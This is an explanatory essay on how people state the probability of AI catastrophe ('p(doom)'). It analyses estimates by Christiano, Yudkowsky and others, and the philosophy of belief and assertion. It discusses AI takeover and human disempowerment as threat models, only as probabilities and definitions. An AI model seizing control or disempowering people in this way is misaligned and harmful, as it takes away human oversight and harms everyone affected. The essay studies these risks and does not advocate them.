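# How Much Confidence a Claim of Doom Must Carry: Probability, Wording and Audiences in the Debate over AI Catastrophe

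## What a claim of doom has to specify

"AI doom" is an informal name for the prospect that artificial intelligence kills everyone or leaves the survivors with no control over what happens next. Most people who worry about it have in mind superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. They fear that it might pursue goals its makers did not intend and that nobody could then switch it off. Others worry more about what people would do with such systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses "doom" for both kinds of danger, including bioweapons, crippling cyberattacks and machines that escape human control.

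People disagree about how probable an AI catastrophe is, and they phrase their views differently. One says that humanity is doomed, another that catastrophe is likely, and another that its chance is 10%. Each phrase expresses a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) or as a percentage. "p(doom)" means someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future.

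The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on the discussion site LessWrong. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it, and suggested that doom sells. The term remained insiders' slang until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Such numbers had become front-page news by September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

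The notation looks more exact than it is. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain tells listeners very little if it names neither the town nor the day. A claim about doom likewise has to specify four things: the event, the time horizon (the date by which or the period in which the event is supposed to happen), the condition (whatever the speaker is taking for granted), and the holder (the person whose belief it is).

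### Event, horizon, condition and holder

The predicted event might be the death of all humans, the death of most humans, or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. It might also be permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but their descendants lose most of what they could have had.

It is easy to substitute one of these for another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition: AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would get about as far as a private citizen trying to stop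 the US military. Christiano added that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" in the transition. The line under Wells's title is that AI will probably kill most of us. That line replaces the takeover in Christiano's quoted words with deaths, and his "many" with "most". It also drops a condition, because Christiano was describing what would happen if a takeover came. Someone who gives takeover a 30% chance, and thinks that half of all takeovers would kill most people, gives a 15% chance to most people dying that way, and so thinks AI probably won't kill most of us.

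The probability of doom can depend heavily on the period it covers. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so two people with identical beliefs could give answers that differ by a factor of six. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists readings that include AI killing us within five to ten years and within 80 to 200 years, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the indefinite future. Some speakers also count from an event, such as the arrival of powerful AI, instead of from today. If engineers build powerful AI in 2045 and it kills everyone in 2054, a forecast of extinction "within ten years of powerful AI" would be right, but a forecast of extinction "by 2050" would be wrong.

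A condition changes the number by taking some of the uncertainty off the table. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence in the period in question". Then

P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom | S) + P(not S) × P(doom | not S)

where the bar means "supposing". The terms with the bar are conditional probabilities. For a speaker who thinks doom from AI requires superintelligence, the second product is close to zero, and a 40% chance of S together with a 50% chance of doom supposing S gives 20%. Either 50% or 20% is an honest answer to "what's your p(doom)?" Bengio's much-quoted 20%, from 2023, had this sort of structure. Among its inputs were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a chance of more than 50% that AI, or the people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. He could have led with the larger number and changed nothing about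 what he believed.

The condition also affects which disagreements are relevant. King points out that people who disagree about p(doom) may be disagreeing about whether language models can ever lead to human-level AI, whether human-level AI would quickly turn into superintelligence, or how hard it is to align a superintelligence (to give it the goals its makers intend). If a claim assumes superintelligence, only the last of these matters.

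Many conditions concern human effort, and these are the hardest to pin down. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes for better odds with realistic policy responses, though he still regards the risk as exceptionally high. A listener who misses the "if" will mistake his warning about one course of action for a forecast.

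"If nobody does anything" is also ambiguous. In an online exchange in 2023, Christiano put the chance of takeover with no effort to avoid it at about 50%, and another participant put it at 95% or more. Christiano meant that nobody tries, while the other participant meant that people try but their efforts prove insufficient, whatever the true size of the danger. The second wording almost guarantees a figure near 100%, since an insufficient effort is one that fails to prevent the disaster. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent possibility. Companies want their products to work, and it is hard to say where ordinary engineering care stops and an effort to avoid takeover starts.

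Finally, the claim has to specify who holds the estimate. Naming the person may not be enough, because one person can hold two numbers. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies a book on the subject, includes Hinton's 2024 statement that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. Axios reports his estimate as 10% to 20%. The higher figure is his independent impression, based only on his own reasoning about the problem. The lower one is his all-things-considered view, which makes allowance for other well-informed people who worry less.

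An all-things-considered probability and an independent impression have different uses, and neither is the "real" one. A person deciding how to act wants the all-things-considered number. Anyone averaging many opinions, as surveys of experts do, is better off with independent impressions, because if respondents have already shifted towards their colleagues' views, the average counts those colleagues twice.

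Reports can also make it unclear whose belief a number represents. A headline that puts "OpenAI board member" before a percentage describes Christiano's role accurately, but a hurried reader may well mistake the percentage for the company's view. He spoke only for himself in the Toronto lectures.

### Christiano's figures in 2023

A short post that Christiano published in April 2023 illustrates this well. People had misread a few numbers he gave on a podcast, so he answered several versions of the question in one place. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded after leaving OpenAI. At OpenAI he had helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that later made ChatGPT possible.

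He first distinguished dying from having a bad future, because AI systems might take over and leave people alive. He also distinguished deaths caused by AI from deaths that happen soon after AI arrives, because rapid technological change might kill us in another way, such as through a more destructive kind of war. He defined "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most" people as more than half.

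| Outcome | Credence, April 2023 | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for takeover; 9% for mass death without takeover; 15% for other failures |

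The "other failures" in the bottom row include a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people driving themselves crazy. All the figures take into account the efforts people will make to prevent disaster.

In this table, Christiano gives a probability of about one in five that most people die, one in nine that most people die because of an AI takeover, and one in seven that AI built by humans themselves takes over. In May 2023, the press reported 50% instead. One newspaper headline gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom" and credited the estimate to ChatGPT's creator. An online table of some forty people's p(doom) figures still lists Christiano at 50%, with the breakdown in a footnote. A post on social media presented 50% as his probability of AI killing everyone. Christiano replied that this was not really right, that the number seemed to refer to humanity irreversibly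 messing up its future, and that he generally didn't know what people meant by p(doom).

Those two readings differ greatly, because 26 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. On these numbers, even an AI takeover kills most people within the decade only about half the time. The list has no separate entry for human extinction. Christiano labeled the 9% "extinction" when he added up the bottom row, but conceded that this was imprecise when a reader asked about it.

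He also told readers not to put much weight on the numbers. They were best guesses, good to "0.5 significant figures", and he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job. He did not recommend deferring even to that estimate, still less to the others. So the most widely repeated figure, the 46% rounded up to a half, depended heavily on guesses he had made in passing.

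These were Christiano's beliefs in spring 2023, and he has since published others. In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. (A constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the risk to be higher in the later years.) In November, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the higher figure. He may have changed his mind during two months of fast progress. Some of the difference may also come from the period covered, since "the next year" said in September includes the last months of 2026, while "next year" said in November may mean all of 2027. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation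 board member says* (2026) reports that he used words instead of numbers at the lectures, describing a "high risk" within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months.

The 2026 figures neither contradict nor confirm the 22% from 2023, because the 2023 figure had no end date. A person can consistently give 15% for the next three years and a much higher probability for the long run.

### Extinction or disempowerment

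The event causes the most trouble of the four blanks, mostly because "doom" can mean either human extinction or a wider loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and the philosopher Toby Ord likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies under either definition. So does a future in which superintelligent machines leave humans the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe, a few billion galaxies, for themselves, though many people would not call that doom.

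A speaker who takes doom to mean extinction can therefore give a low p(doom), such as 20%, while putting the chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense at 95%, because they expect disempowerment almost for certain. In a 2025 interview, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, put existential risk at 0% to 10%. That is an ordinary estimate if he meant extinction, but in Bostrom's sense it would mean he was at least 90% confident that humanity will keep most of its potential, which is a strikingly optimistic view of what superintelligence will do.

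A commenter on King's essay illustrated the problem with a dialogue. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, and Bob asks why AIs would kill everyone. Bob's own figure is 5%, and he thinks building AI is worth the risk. Both expect disempowerment but not mass killing. They seem to disagree about the facts, though they agree on them, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is that Bob considers disempowerment an acceptable consequence of building AI.

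The ambiguity can also make extinction sound more likely than the speaker thinks it is. Someone who privately puts extinction at 50% can announce a p(doom) of 95% by counting every future in which AIs end up with a sizeable share of the universe. The audience will take the 95% as the chance that everyone dies.

One objection is that the wide definition was a mistake. People judge the future from where they stand now, and few would call a civilisation doomed if it flourished for a million years around one star. Similarly, when we call a war existential for a country, we mean that the country may cease to exist, not just that its growth prospects may suffer. This seems right as a point about English, and it supports using "doom" narrowly, but a listener still has to guess whether the speaker has done so.

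Some people also object that the two meanings hardly differ in practice. They think an AI that seized nearly everything would be very unlikely to respect human beings enough to leave them in peace, so almost all the probability of disempowerment is probability of death. Others think that keeping humans alive would require so little of a superintelligence that even a faint regard for them would be enough. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, about half of all takeovers are survivable, at least for the first ten years. The likelihood of surviving a takeover is part of the dispute, so neither side can build its answer into the definition of "doom" and expect the other to accept it.

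There is a little evidence about how people use the word "doom". In an informal poll on a forum for effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), 21 people marked the mildest scenario they would still count as doom, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment. Twenty-one volunteers from one forum can't establish how anyone else uses the word, but the poll shows that opinion splits even among people who choose to discuss the subject. Assuming human-level AI, the poll's organiser himself gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without one.

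*Taboo P(doom)* imagines two people with the same p(doom). One fears that machines will strip humans for their atoms, while the other fears a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may even live very well. Preventing these outcomes plausibly calls for different measures, but the shared number would give the two people the impression that they were allies with a common plan.

### Who counts as a doomer

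Critics call people who hold any of these worries "doomers", a term as vague as "doom" itself. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, separates three senses. In the broadest, a doomer thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent, a view that many researchers and several heads of AI companies share. In a stronger sense, a doomer thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The best-known examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In the strongest sense, a doomer thinks extinction is inevitable and trying to prevent it is a waste of time. Few people who worry about AI are this fatalistic, but outsiders may well assume they are if they know the word from the climate debate, where such fatalism is often criticized.

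Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications for the same institute, proposed replacing the label "doomer" with four bands. People whose p(doom) is under 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Those at around 2–20% are "AGI-wary", those at 20–80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". The names haven't caught on, but the bands are useful because they separate people with very different views whom "doomer" lumps together, such as Hubinger, at "over 10%", and Yudkowsky, at "over 95%".

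The event must still be specified before the bands can be used to classify anyone. Christiano's 2023 estimates place him in the wary band if the event is most people dying in a takeover (11%), but in the alarmed band if it is a takeover (22%) or an irreversibly messed-up future (46%).

Suppose a speaker has specified all four things: she means extinction, within thirty years, assuming the world carries on roughly as it is, and the belief is her own considered one. She still has to choose her words, and "doom" is awkward because it can suggest that a terrible event is also fated. "p(doom)" no longer suggests this, since it would be odd to report a 10% chance of something fated, but "we are doomed" still largely does. Her credence might be 97%, 60% or 8%. Which of these would entitle her to say "we are doomed"?

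## The view that "doomed" means nearly certain

On the strictest view, only the speaker at 97% may say "doomed", and even she may be overstating her case. Dictionary definitions support this view. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines *doomed* as "certain to fail, suffer, die, etc." According to Merriam-Webster, to doom something is to fix its fate or to make its failure or destruction certain, and Dictionary.com's definition of *doom* includes "unavoidable ill fortune". In older English a doom was a law or a judge's sentence, and the modern word still suggests that the outcome is settled.

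Someone who calls humanity doomed seems to claim both that ruin is very probable and that nothing anyone can still do will prevent it. A person can believe either claim without the other.

### High probability and inevitability

Suppose two patients each have a 95% chance of dying within the year if nothing changes. Maria has an infection, and a drug would cut her risk to 5%. Tom has a disease that no drug affects. Most English speakers would call Tom doomed but not Maria, although their current risk is the same. If a doctor told Maria that she was doomed, she might reasonably assume that treatment was useless and die of a curable infection.

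Write D for the disaster and *a* for each thing that people could do about it. The overall probability is an average over what they might do:

P(D) = Σ P(*a*) × P(D | *a*)

Disaster is probable if this average is high. It is inevitable, or as good as inevitable, if P(D | *a*) is high even for the best *a* on the list. If disaster is inevitable in this sense, it is also probable, because an average can't be lower than its smallest member. But it can be probable without being inevitable, as it is for Maria, whose best option leaves her with a 5% risk.

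Now suppose that Maria distrusts doctors, and that there is only a 5% chance she will take the drug. Her overall chance of dying is then about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Her sister might well say that she is doomed, while her doctor, who is still trying to persuade her, would not. Even if they agree on every number, they disagree about whether to treat Maria's refusal as settled or as a choice she has yet to make. Much of the argument about AI is similar, since people could refrain from building superintelligence but may well not.

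The 90% doesn't imply that persuasion is pointless. The forecast includes a guess about what people will do, so it can't be a reason for them not to do it. Cicero reports an ancient version of the mistaken inference, in which a sick man reasons that a doctor is no use because he is already fated either to recover or to die. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that the man may be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

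A person's fate can also be settled when nobody is nearly certain what it is. A woman waiting for a biopsy result may have a 30% chance of an incurable tumour. Nothing she does can alter the result, but she doesn't know what it will be. She can properly say "I may be doomed", where "may" expresses the uncertainty. In the same way, someone might think there is a 30% chance both that the problem of controlling superintelligence is insoluble and that someone will build it regardless. The strict view allows that person to say that humanity may be doomed, but not that it is doomed.

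### What a flat statement commits the speaker to

The other argument for the strict view comes from the philosophy of language and applies to any unhedged sentence, not just those containing "doomed". The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". A person who says flatly that the shop is open presents herself as knowing it, and if she was guessing, she has broken the rule even if the shop is open.

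The evidence for this rule is the way people talk. "The shop is open, but I don't know that it is" sounds contradictory, though both halves could be true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that "How do you know?" is a fair response to a flat statement even when the statement wasn't about anyone's knowledge. If the speaker falls back on "well, probably", listeners take her to have replaced her claim with a weaker one. Even a high chance of being right doesn't seem to be enough. Someone who holds one lottery ticket among millions and hasn't heard the draw can't properly say that her ticket lost.

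If the rule is right, a speaker at 60% should not say "we are doomed", because she doesn't know it and would fall back on "probably" if asked. The rule is also a problem for a speaker at 97%. It requires knowledge, and the lottery example suggests that no probability below 100% is enough for knowledge by itself, so she would also need the right kind of grounds. We can know that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though we can't predict where each molecule will go, because we understand melting well and have seen it many times. Whether she can know that we are doomed depends on whether anyone understands superintelligence that well.

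Forecasts may be an exception. The philosopher Matthew Weiner imagines a naval captain who has watched enemy ships manoeuvre all day and tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." The captain doesn't know this, yet his statement seems proper. Perhaps people hear a statement about the future as a prediction and hold it to a lower standard. Defenders of the rule deny that such cases refute it. In their favour, it would be odd for the captain to add "but I don't know that they will".

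I think the captain's remark does weaken the argument, or at least its application to doom.

"We are doomed" is also a forecast. But a stranger who reads a flat forecast in a headline, unlike the lieutenant listening to his captain, doesn't know what the forecaster has seen or how far to trust them.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky has come closer than any other well-known figure to saying outright that humanity is doomed and meaning it. On April 1, 2022, he published a LessWrong post whose title announced that his institute had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, or even try very hard, and that people who understood this should still try to improve the odds, without pretending the odds were good. He added that doubling the chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%".

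The date caused some confusion, and so did a closing answer in which he pretended that the post was a joke. Bensinger wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares approved, saying that the pessimism was real and only the title and closing answer were jokes.

The post's scoring system shows, however, that the zero was not literal. Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in the log odds of survival, log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives. On this scale a project earns one point, or bit, each time it doubles the odds. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. At a true zero the log odds are minus infinity and doubling the odds achieves nothing, so the system assumes some chance of survival. Readers still couldn't tell how large a chance he meant, and one wondered whether it was 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. A colleague at the institute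 took the zero to mean a chance too low to estimate well, but said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion.

In the post, he asked himself whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, and answered, "Don't be ridiculous." But he saw very little that would help. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In terms of the formula above, he thought that P(D | *a*) was close to 1 for nearly every *a* within reach, which is very near the dictionary sense of "doomed."

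Many readers disliked the post, though often for reasons unrelated to its probabilities. A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants for the sake of argument that humanity is "very likely doomed" and objects to the recommended state of mind, which its author found depressing and demotivating. (In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand.)

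Not all of his colleagues were as confident. In a 2021 survey, Bensinger asked researchers how likely it was that humanity would lose most of the value of its future because AI systems pursued unintended goals. The five respondents from the institute answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is very small, but three of the answers fall well short of near-certainty, even though outsiders associate that view with the institute more than with any other organisation.

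### The "if" in the book's title

By January 2024, the institute (MIRI, 2024) expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. That would make little sense unless there was some chance of persuading governments to stop the technology. The title of the book that followed also leaves open that possibility.

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and an understanding of AI "remotely like" those of today, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title omits the condition about methods and understanding, so it is stronger than the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are not exaggerating for effect, and also that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent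 it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to be certain even of the conditional in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison to their lips. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would expect the person shouting to mention it. They write that they believe people will die "with very high probability" if the international community doesn't intervene.

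The authors can disclaim complete certainty and still think they know that the conditional is true, just as people know where they parked their cars without being completely certain. A strict follower of Williamson might call the disclaimer a retreat from "everyone dies" to "everyone probably dies", but that seems too harsh. The comparison with poison shows that an unhedged "you'll die" is an ordinary way to give a warning in English. It gives less support to the authors' confidence in their own warning, since poisons have killed many people and no superintelligence has killed anyone.

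Yudkowsky has defended the bluntness. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist and that at some point someone "just has to say what's actually happening". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the institute and its more moderate allies both say what they honestly believe, and that each happens to think its own style is also better public relations.

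### From the conditional to the overall probability

A person can be nearly certain that superintelligence would cause human extinction if built, yet far from certain that extinction will happen. Suppose she gives a 95% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence and a 60% chance that someone does. If not building it means survival, her overall figure is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, so she thinks extinction is only somewhat more likely than not. Her overall figure can't exceed her probability that someone builds superintelligence, so to reach 95% she would have to be at least 95% sure that every attempt to prevent its construction will fail.

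The rows below use invented numbers, apart from the last, which roughly matches the views of a critic discussed further on.

| What the speaker thinks | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be lethal, and governments may well stop it | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| It would be lethal, and nobody will stop it | 98% | 95% | 93% |
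| It would be lethal, but the technology is out of reach | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| It is coming, and will probably turn out all right | 90% | 3% | 3% |

Only the second speaker comes close to meaning "we are doomed" in the strict sense, though the first three agree completely with the book's title. The last two reach almost the same overall figure for opposite reasons, and they would agree on little about what to do.

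The third position resembles the computer scientist Newport's argument, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. This argument disputes whether the condition will be met but does not address the conditional claim itself. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book summarizes some of their arguments that people could build superintelligence, including that companies could use AI to automate AI research and that no law of physics keeps machine minds below human ones. Whether people will build it also depends on politics, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares place their hopes.

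### Whether anyone could be so sure

Most critics who take the danger seriously object to the 95% itself. Astral Codex Ten (2023) collected estimates ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky, with the average person working on AI alignment at about 30%. The figures are old and come from different questions, but they show that Yudkowsky's confidence was unusual among people who knew his arguments.

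One reviewer of the book puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, based on five things that could prevent it. He gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that today's training methods turn out to be good enough, and, if they don't, a 70% chance that researchers find better ones. He then gives roughly even odds that a dramatic near miss leads governments to shut the technology down, and a 20% chance that even a hostile superintelligence couldn't kill everyone. Multiplying the chances that each fails gives about 3%. He adds that a pessimist who thought each safeguard 90% likely to fail would get only 59%.

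A well-known objection is that this reasoning commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about even odds at each, and multiplied them to get 2%. But if Trump cleared the first three, that would show Silver had underestimated him, and he would probably clear the rest. Similarly, if today's methods and their successors both fail, the problem is probably very hard and the other safeguards are probably weak too.

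This is a good reason to distrust the 2.6%, but it doesn't justify 95%. If each figure already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, as the reviewer says his do, then multiplying them is correct, and the only question is whether his estimates fully account for those failures. If superintelligence is built, four safeguards remain. For the probability of doom in that case to reach 95%, each safeguard could have, on average, only about a 1.3% chance of working.

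Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that the safeguards are not really separate. They named their introduction "Hard calls and easy calls", and they regard everyone's death as an easy call, like the melting of the ice cube. If a superintelligence is as capable and alien as they think, all four safeguards fail for the same reason. The argument is coherent, but it depends entirely on one premise about a kind of mind that nobody has observed, and they would need to be at least 95% sure of that premise. Lawfare's reviewer objects that their case rests on unsettled questions.

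Other people's opinions make such confidence even harder to keep. Suppose that someone's reasoning gives a 99% chance of doom, but she allows a 20% chance that the well-informed people who disagree with her are right, and their estimates average 20%. Her all-things-considered figure falls to about 83% (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.20). She can report the 99% as her independent impression, but it would be hard for her to claim that she knows we are doomed. Soares's view has also changed over time. In 2014 a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose to double digits after an encouraging conference in Puerto Rico, then fell back as the politics got worse. It is good to change one's mind with the evidence, but these changes suggest that the judgment is difficult.

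### Whether a call to act contradicts the claim

The other common complaint is that it is inconsistent to call doom inevitable and also ask people to prevent it. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, wrote when the book came out that its authors were "wrong about doom being inevitable", and that presenting it as a foregone conclusion doesn't help solve the problem. Readers who knew the book protested that it explicitly says the opposite about four times.

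The complaint fails against the book's actual claim. "If you drink that, you'll die" is a reason not to drink, and a stronger one the surer the speaker is. On the figures used above, a treaty that cuts the chance of building superintelligence by ten percentage points cuts the chance of extinction by 9.5 points. If the chance of extinction given superintelligence were only 3%, the same treaty would cut the overall chance of extinction by just 0.3 points. Near-certainty about the conditional therefore makes the treaty look more valuable rather than pointless, though it makes other actions look worse. Someone who is nearly sure that every superintelligence built with today's methods will be lethal has little reason to fund improvements to those methods, and the reviewer whose estimate is 2.6% worries that readers will give up on technical research that he thinks could succeed.

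The conditional form only works as an answer, though, if people can refrain from building superintelligence. If the authors also thought that some company or country was bound to build it whatever anyone did, the "if" would make no practical difference, and they would be in the position that Yudkowsky came close to in 2022. Their answer therefore depends on a political judgment that governments might agree to stop and might manage to enforce the agreement. They are much less confident about that than about the machines.

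It also protects only the conditional sentence. Someone who shortens "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to "we are doomed" has dropped the condition that made the call to action consistent. And on the strict view, the woman who gives a 57% chance that AI will kill everyone still can't call humanity doomed, even though she thinks that outcome more likely than survival.

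## The view that more likely than not is enough

Many people would find that verdict too strict. The woman who puts the probability at 57% expects AI to kill everyone. If a friend asked her how she thinks things will end, "I don't know" would be true, but it would leave out the most important thing she believes about the future. On a more relaxed view, someone who says "we are doomed" is reporting a belief, and people can believe things without being nearly sure of them.

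How sure they have to be depends on how belief relates to credence. The philosopher Richard Foley gave the best-known answer, which he called the Lockean thesis because John Locke had made some suggestive remarks along the same lines. As a rule, it runs:

S believes p if and only if S's credence in p is at least t

Here S is a person, p is a statement, and t is a belief threshold, a fixed number between 0 and 1, though some philosophers let it rise with the stakes. One can read the rule as an account of what belief is, on which believing a statement is having a high enough credence in it. One can also read it as a standard of rationality, on which people should believe exactly those statements that deserve a high enough credence.

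Philosophers usually put t above 0.5. A person's credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, so if t were 0.5, someone with no idea how a coin will land would believe both that it will land heads and that it won't. If t were 0.4, a person who gave extinction a 45% chance would believe both that AI will kill us all and that it won't. Any t above 0.5 prevents this, because two numbers that add up to 1 can't both be more than 0.5. A threshold of 1 would leave people with almost no beliefs, because few of us are completely certain even that tomorrow's train will leave from its usual platform.

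That still leaves a wide range of possible thresholds. If t is 0.51, the woman at 57% believes that AI will kill everyone, but if t is 0.9, she does not. Foley thought the threshold was vague. "More likely than not" is the lowest threshold at which a person cannot believe both a statement and its negation.

### The lottery and the preface

Every threshold below 1 has an awkward consequence, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. If the threshold t is 0.99, you therefore believe of each ticket that it will lose. You also believe that some ticket will win, because you are certain of it, but your thousand beliefs about losing tickets together imply that none will.

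A higher threshold doesn't help. In a lottery with n tickets, each has a 1 − 1/n chance of losing, which meets a threshold of t when n is at least 1/(1 − t). A hundred tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.99, and a million for 0.999999. We tend to expect rational people to believe "p and q" if they believe p and believe q, and to hold beliefs that don't contradict one another. So no fixed threshold below 1 is compatible with both expectations. Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected the first expectation. Other philosophers conclude that a high probability isn't enough for belief, and that before the draw you should believe only that ticket 1 will very probably lose.

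With a low threshold, three possible outcomes are enough to make a person's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose Nadia gives a 40% chance that AI causes human extinction, a 25% chance that it disempowers humanity without killing everyone, and a 35% chance that it turns out well. If the threshold for belief is 55%, she believes that extinction won't happen (60%), that disempowerment won't happen (75%) and that things won't turn out well (65%), although she is certain that one of the three will happen. An interviewer who heard only one of these beliefs could honestly present her as an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which one it was.

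The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, raises a similar problem without a lottery. A historian writes a book containing 500 statements. She has checked each of them and is 99% confident in each, so with t = 0.99 she believes them all. In the preface she apologises for the remaining errors, because she believes there are some. If the errors are independent, the chance that the book has none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so her belief that it contains a mistake also passes the threshold.

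Denying that bare statistics can ever justify a belief might resolve the lottery paradox, but it doesn't help with the historian, because she has good evidence for every statement in her book. Most people would let her keep all of her beliefs, including the one in the preface, which makes Kyburg's solution look reasonable. Its drawback for arguments about AI is that a person can then believe every step of an argument without believing that all the steps hold. If a case for doom has seven independent steps and she gives each a 90% chance, the chance she gives to all seven holding is only about 48%.

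### What people mean by "I think"

The paradoxes don't settle where the threshold lies in ordinary English. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) looked at how people use "think" and "believe" and concluded that believing something requires only thinking it likely.

Suppose Claire has bought a large share of the tickets in an office lottery. "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win" sounds confused, but the sentence is fine if we replace "think" with "know". This difference is hard to explain if thinking that something will happen takes much more confidence than finding it probable. The way "think" combines with "not" also suggests that thinking something doesn't require high confidence. "I don't think it will rain" normally means that the speaker thinks it will stay dry, whereas "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean they are certain it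 will stay dry.

Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that English has several other expressions for attributing belief, and that all of them fail such tests of weakness. For instance, "She's convinced it will rain, but she isn't sure" sounds odd. So even if "think" is weak, our ordinary concept of belief may not be. This matters a good deal for the theory of belief, but less for a speaker choosing her words, since "I think" is what people actually say.

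Saying "I think" may require even less confidence. In Mandelkern and Dorst's *Assertion is Weak* (2022), the office lottery has 2,000 tickets. Claire holds 500, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "I think Claire will win" is a natural answer, though her chance is only 25%. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, the Lockean thesis with t above one half requires too much confidence for the English word "think", and so does a standard of "more likely than not".

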